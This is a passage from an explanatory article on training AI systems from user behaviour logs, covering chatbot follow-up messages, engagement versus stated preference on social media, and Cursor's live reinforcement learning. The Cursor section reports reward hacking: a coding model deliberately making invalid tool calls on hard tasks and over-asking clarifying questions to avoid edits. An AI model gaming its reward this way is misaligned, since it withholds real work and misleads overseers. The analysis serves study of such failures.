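The signal for a whole answer is then $\ln p(o\mid x,y)-\ln p(o\mid x)$. Averaged over the messages a user might send, it equals

$$r(x,y)-\ln Z(x,y),$$

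where $r(x,y)$ is the average reward and $Z(x,y)$ makes the probabilities of the messages add up to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret this as implicitly maximising the user's reward.

The second term weakens that interpretation, because it also depends on the answer. If one answer is worth 5 to the user and another 1, regardless of what the user writes next, the term subtracts 5 from the first and 1 from the second, so both get a signal of zero.

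Under the Bayesian assumption, training can even reward mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Users thank it for 90% of right answers and complain about 90% of wrong ones, and half of all messages are complaints. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the answer was wrong from 50% to 90%. The signal for a wrong answer that draws a complaint is therefore $\ln(0.9/0.5)=0.59$, and training would make that answer more likely. Averaged over all messages, right and wrong answers get the same signal.

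The method works in practice because language models treat the complaint as an instruction and write the answer that would have avoided it, rather than treating it as Bayes' rule requires. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

### Results from filtered and random conversations

The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of exchanges with OpenAI's GPT models that people agreed to share in return for free access. Kleine Buening and colleagues first used a subset that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. About 14,000 conversations in this subset contained a follow-up message, giving around 50,000 combinations of conversation, answer and reply. They then repeated the experiment with 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open language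 model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, AI judge) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding, AI judge) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing, AI judge) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

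The filtered conversations improved every score, while the random ones produced smaller gains and a slight loss in mathematics and coding. Several of the changes are below one point and could be due to chance. Still, it is encouraging that ordinary conversations did little harm despite their changes of subject.

Copying the logged answers can't explain the improvement, because those answers were often worse than what the model could already write. When a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to copy the answers in the filtered conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. Training it with the follow-up messages instead raised the scores to 46.1 and 83.2. Pairing each answer with a reply from a different conversation would test more directly whether the content of the replies matters.

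The method also adapted models to individual tastes. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model's responses beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. But another language model both simulated the user and judged the results, and as the user it was told to comment only on its assigned style. Real users comment less often and have more than one preference.

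Using replies as evidence doesn't solve the problem of silence, because the last answer in a conversation never gets a reply. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 filtered conversations contained only one answer, so the method couldn't use them. Some of those users presumably left because the answer gave them what they needed.

### Are users' messages a good training signal?

A year earlier, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had reached a less favourable conclusion in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They examined WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, and labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was very common in longer conversations, but most of it was negative, and an automatic detector found only 36% of it.

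Praise was a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than random requests, and in both collections they were slightly more toxic. Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused. An algorithm that reinforces praised answers would also reinforce such compliance.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on criticism. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or without using the complaint or the original answer. The researchers then trained two smaller models to copy the new answers. The table gives the results for WildChat, where higher scores are better.

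| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
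| New answers to criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, hand-written conversations, but worsened them on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model follow instructions less closely.

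A complaint can also contain a new request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Training on the revised answer would teach a model to give vegan recipes to everyone. Don-Yehiya et al. used a language model to check whether each piece of feedback should apply to all users with the same question, and only 48% passed.

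This problem also affects Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, yet their models became slightly better at following precise instructions. This may be because their token-level method changes only the parts of the original answer that the user's reply makes more or less likely, whereas Liu and colleagues' models copied whole answers that another model had rewritten to suit one user. The two studies also used different models and benchmarks, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

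Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation is at fault. They asked models to improve flawed answers with and without the user's feedback, and an AI judge checked whether each revision fixed the problem. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed answers from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when they asked the judge only which revision was better, it often chose the one written without feedback. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

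Some evidence for this bias comes from a more controlled experiment, in which the researchers inserted errors into good answers, for example by deleting a safety condition from a database command, so they knew what a correct revision should contain. When the large model fixed the error with feedback but not without it, the judge still chose the uncorrected revision or called a tie 45% of the time. Benchmarks with AI judges, including most of those in both training studies, may therefore underestimate what models learn from users.

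The results from real conversations are weaker. "Fixed" there means that the revision did what the user's message asked, and a model that has read the message will do that more often. Human checkers agreed well with the judge on the inserted errors (kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations. Researchers could test the signal by asking the people who wrote the messages which revision they had wanted, without training on the answers.

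## Whether behaviour shows what users want, and what happens when it is optimised

An inferred reward function that explains everything users did could still describe any of three things. It might describe what users do, in that it predicts their next click. It might describe what they would choose if they had time to think and knew how the session would turn out. Or it might describe what is good for them, which can differ from both. For example, someone with no training may decide, after careful thought, to repair a gas boiler. They want a repair guide, but an engineer's phone number would do them more good.

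A log is direct evidence only of what users do. Suppose someone opens a video site to learn how to change a tap washer and leaves 50 minutes later.

| Reason for the long session | Would the user choose it on reflection? | Is it good for the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Delight: they discover that they enjoy plumbing videos | Yes | Probably |
| Compulsion: they keep watching whatever plays next | No | Probably not |
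| Failure: none of the videos covers their kind of tap | No | No |

A reward for each minute of viewing fits all three explanations equally well.

### Long sessions in search logs

*Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) describes two long search sessions. One user spent 35 minutes trying to find out whether tax software bought one year would still work the next. Another spent 12 minutes reading about career development. The first user was struggling and the second was exploring, but both typed four queries and clicked on several results.

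Paid judges labelled 3,000 long sessions from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Hassan and colleagues used the labels to train models that could accurately tell whether a user was struggling or exploring. Details such as nearly identical queries in quick succession can therefore be more informative than the length of a session. But the judges saw only the queries, pages and times, so their labels describe how a session looks to an outsider, and they had no option to label a session as compulsive.

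An operator who mistakes users' struggling for success may favour a broken product. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a Bing experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the adverts looked better by comparison.

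Kohavi and colleagues recommend splitting the number of queries into parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

If queries per session rise by 15% and sessions per user fall by 4%, queries per user still rise by about 10%. Kohavi and colleagues treat sessions per user as the better sign of success, since satisfied people come back. They want queries per session to fall only if users are completing their tasks, because people who give up also type fewer queries.

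### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Counting return visits helps identify failure, but compulsive users come back too. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user as two selves that share one stream of behaviour. The reflective self decides whether to visit and wants to leave when the content stops being worthwhile. The impulsive self reacts faster, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

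Four numbers describe a session.

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that self is still interested.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self remains interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- $W$ is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

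The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. The impulsive self then prolongs the session by an average of $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected session length $T$ and net value $S$ are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't visit at all. The table uses $\bar v=3$ and $W=1$.

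| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average session from two items to five. One makes the user much better off and the other worse off, but an operator who sees only average session lengths can't tell them apart. If the operator keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions has zero value to the user.

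Moreishness isn't always harmful, because exciting content may also be more valuable. Suppose $q=0.5$ and the average value rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v=3+2p$. The user is then best off at $p=0.5$, with sessions of three items and a net value of 5. Sessions are longest at about $p=0.88$, where the user consumes 9.5 items and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only up to $p=0.5$.

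Engagement can also mislead when the user has no impulsive self. Suppose one short video explains the whole repair and is worth 6, while a series spreads the explanation over an average of four videos worth 2 each. With $W=1$, the short video has a net value of 5 and the series 4, but the series gets four times as many views. According to a theorem in the paper, whenever the most engaging content is strictly less valuable than the best content, it either is more moreish or holds interest for longer with less value per item.

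Conversely, engagement is a reasonable target if all the content has similar value and none of it is very moreish. Suppose $p$ never exceeds 0.05, average values stay within 0.1 of 3, and sessions with the best content last two items. The paper's bound then limits the loss from maximising engagement to about 0.56, compared with a value of about 4 for the best content. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content that isn't very moreish to salad, and moreish content to crisps, which a host shouldn't keep refilling just because the guests keep eating them.

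The model is theoretical and does not measure real users. It relies on the value judgement that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Choosing between planner and reward pairs requires a normative assumption of this kind. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. People who underestimate how long they will stay would keep returning to content that makes them worse off, and their return visits would look like approval.

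### Anchoring value to one trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to infer value from many behaviours at once. They used three days of data on how millions of Twitter users responded to notifications about tweets. They treated value as a hidden variable $V$, equal to 1 if the user valued the notification, and estimated $P(V=1\mid\text{behaviours})$.

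Behaviour alone can't determine what $V$ means, so the method needs an anchor, one signal whose meaning the operator already knows. Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They also assumed that users value half of all notifications, which mainly affects the scale of the results.

As a simplified example of how the anchor works, suppose users don't value half of all notifications and press the button only on those. If they press it on 2% of all notifications, they press it on 4% of the ones they don't value. If they press it on 2.8% of the notifications they clicked on, then it seems they didn't value 2.8/4, or 70%, of those. That is higher than the 50% for all notifications, so clicking would be a sign of low value.

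But people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, so they are more likely to press the button after clicking. Suppose users press the button 8% of the time after clicking on an unwanted notification. The correct estimate is then that they didn't value 2.8/8, or 35%, of the notifications they clicked on, so clicking is a sign of value.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour.

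| Behaviour | Model without the link from opening to the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

Adding the missing link reversed most of the conclusions. The full model's ranking looks sensible, but the researchers had revised the model partly because the earlier results did not look sensible, so agreement with their expectations is weak evidence that the percentages are right. A simpler model, which treated all behaviours as independent once value was known, produced mostly negative probabilities, so the data could at least be used to rule out some bad assumptions.

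Milli and colleagues list other evidence that an operator should collect. The available behaviours should be rich enough to capture what users value. User research should check why people behave as they do, since some Twitter users "favourited" tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The estimates should predict survey answers, and recommendations that rely on them shouldn't lead more people to complain or leave. They tested only whether the relationships within the model looked reasonable.

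An anchor provides a fixed point for separating liking from the tendency to act, which copy rates lacked. But "See less often" is explicit feedback, so the method isn't fully passive. The method also captures only the kind of value the button measures. Someone who can't stop watching may never press it, even if they later regret the time they spent.

### Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with stated preferences

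Asking people is a more direct way to find out whether engagement matches what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order, without knowing which was which, and rated whether they wanted more tweets like each one.

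| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels better about the other political side | −0.17 |

In a long-running Twitter experiment, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the algorithmically ranked feed. Inferring rewards from viewing would therefore suggest that people strongly prefer the ranked feed, but their ratings favour it only slightly and are unfavourable to its political tweets.

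Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want a feed that flatters their side, and it may still be bad for them or for others. The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with more tweets might get a different result.

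*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between users' stated values and those the algorithm promoted. The study compared 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held in autumn 2024 with the values that posts expressed. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

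Reposting matched people's values more closely than replying did. The correlations for reposting were 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, compared with −0.07 and 0.06 for replying. People often reply because they disagree. This casts doubt on the notification study's estimate that users valued 93% of the notifications they replied to, although replies to notifications in 2020 may have been friendlier. The new evidence is limited, because the analysis of personal engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions were replies.

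### Surveys are biased and sparse too

Stated preferences are an imperfect standard for judging behaviour. In the Twitter audit, participants answered questions about some 20 tweets in a row, and Milli and colleagues couldn't rule out that fatigue affected the answers. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. More generally, people may report the tastes they would like to have.

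Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Participants reported that small changes in wording can change survey answers a lot. For example, asking whether a post makes you angry gives different results from asking whether it would make people angry. Five-point scales produce mostly fours and fives, so YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also look for a question that gives the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

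Few users answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Broad questions about well-being are even harder to use, because changes in ranking usually move the answers by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By conventional statistical standards, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers from each of two groups, and detecting 0.01 takes about 157,000.

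Surveys have an important advantage in that the operator can choose respondents at random, whereas engagement comes disproportionately from a small share of very active users. A larger log doesn't correct this. Random surveys are therefore better suited to checking whether engagement still tracks satisfaction than to replacing engagement as the signal for every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a similar use.

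### Cursor's training on live use

The difference between behaviour and preference matters more once a system learns to produce the behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trains its coding model, Composer, on people's reactions to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues work at Cursor, and no outside group appears to have checked their results.

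Each training cycle takes about five hours.

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records what they do with its work.
2. Software converts these interactions, which amount to billions of tokens, into rewards.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of fixed tests to look for serious regressions.
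5. If the results are good, users get the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Jackson and colleagues prefer real users to simulated ones because a person is much harder to simulate than the computer they are using. With short training cycles, the data also come from nearly the same version of the model that the algorithm is updating, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

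Cursor doesn't publish the full reward formula, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes to users' code. The company reports three results from live comparisons with Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All the changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If the percentages are relative, a dissatisfaction rate of 10% would fall to about 9.7%. The first two measures are also ambiguous. An edit can survive because it is good or because nobody has noticed its bug, and a user may stop complaining because they are satisfied or because complaining didn't help.

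### Two cases of reward hacking

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail.

Suppose success gives a reward of 1, failure gives −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. Attempting the task gives an average reward of $0.2-0.8=-0.6$. A broken call gives 0 because the training data exclude it, so breaking the call is better than trying. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which in this example would lower their reward to −1, below the average for attempting the task.

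In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted it to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, although Jackson and colleagues don't explain how.

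Both cases resemble the problem of silence in copy data, because the reward treated missing evidence as neutral and the model could influence when evidence was missing. An assistant trained on complaints could also learn to give answers that are hard to check, since users rarely complain about errors they can't see.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught with live users than in a simulation, because real people are trying to get things done and will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. This is true, but it's hardest to ensure that the reward does capture what users want. Users notice when an assistant stops writing code, but they are much less likely to notice flattery or a security flaw that appears months later. If a hack pleases them, engineers receive no complaint to investigate.

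### How optimisation changes the next log

A system trained on logs also changes the behaviour that the next logs record. Suppose a fifth of the posts in a feed are provocative, and users reply to 10% of provocative posts and 5% of others. Each week, the operator sets the share of provocative posts equal to the share of last week's replies that went to such posts.

| Week | Provocative posts in the feed | Share of replies that go to provocative posts |
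|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% |

The users are still twice as likely to reply to a provocative post as to any other, but the log seems to show a rapidly growing taste for provocation. Comparing replies per view instead of total replies would reveal the mistake, though it wouldn't show whether users like the posts they reply to.

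Epstein and colleagues propose that something similar happens on X. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted favourite. If people reply to posts that conflict with their values, the algorithm will show them more such posts, which will draw more replies. The findings fit this explanation, but Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it with a causal experiment.

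Real users also adapt. They follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so even a chronological feed eventually reflects past recommendations. Authors write more of what gets attention. Some users leave, which can make the logs of those who remain look better. Suppose 60 users rate a service 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it 3, for an average of 6. If 30 of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to 7.3, although nobody is happier with the service.

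### Checks that could detect drift

Comparing each new version with the last one can miss a slow decline. If every update made a service 0.1% worse, ordinary tests would not detect the drop, but four updates a day for a month would make the service about 11% worse. An operator can guard against this by keeping a random group of users on an old version, or on a system without the learned reward, for months or years.

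Long comparisons have reversed conclusions drawn from shorter ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

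The operator should count people who leave as well as those who stay. Suppose that in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the value of users' time elsewhere is spread evenly between 0 and 3, with $\bar v=3$ and $q=0.5$. Raising moreishness from 0 to 0.75 lengthens the average visit from two items to five, which would look like a great success to an operator who tracked only session length. But total viewing is unchanged, and 60% of users stop visiting, starting with those whose time elsewhere is worth most.

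Return visits still do not prove that users value a site, because that inference assumes that continued use signals value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a break and seeing how many people leave immediately. If many do, they may have been continuing only on impulse. The paper also suggests watching whether more users switch on break reminders as the operator optimises for engagement. Neither test requires users to rate anything.

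Asking a random sample of users how satisfied they were with a session can distinguish cases with the same average session length. The table compares the two kinds of content from the earlier example that average five items per session.

| Items in the session | Net value, content that holds interest | Net value, moreish content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 20 | −1.5 |

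If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish. The operator can also ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the example, users of the moreish content want two items and consume five, and the three extra items imply that $p=0.75$. However, zero regretted time would be a poor goal, because the operator would also reach it if nobody visited.

Cursor's experience suggests tracking AI assistant behaviour that the reward doesn't directly measure, such as how often the model asks questions, abandons a task or makes an edit. A sudden change in any of these can reveal reward hacking while the reward is still rising. It also helps to keep some measures out of training, since a model can learn to exploit any measure that affects its reward.

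These checks mostly compare behaviour with what users would choose on reflection. Finding out what is good for users requires evidence from outside the session, such as whether the tap still drips a week later or the code still works after six months.
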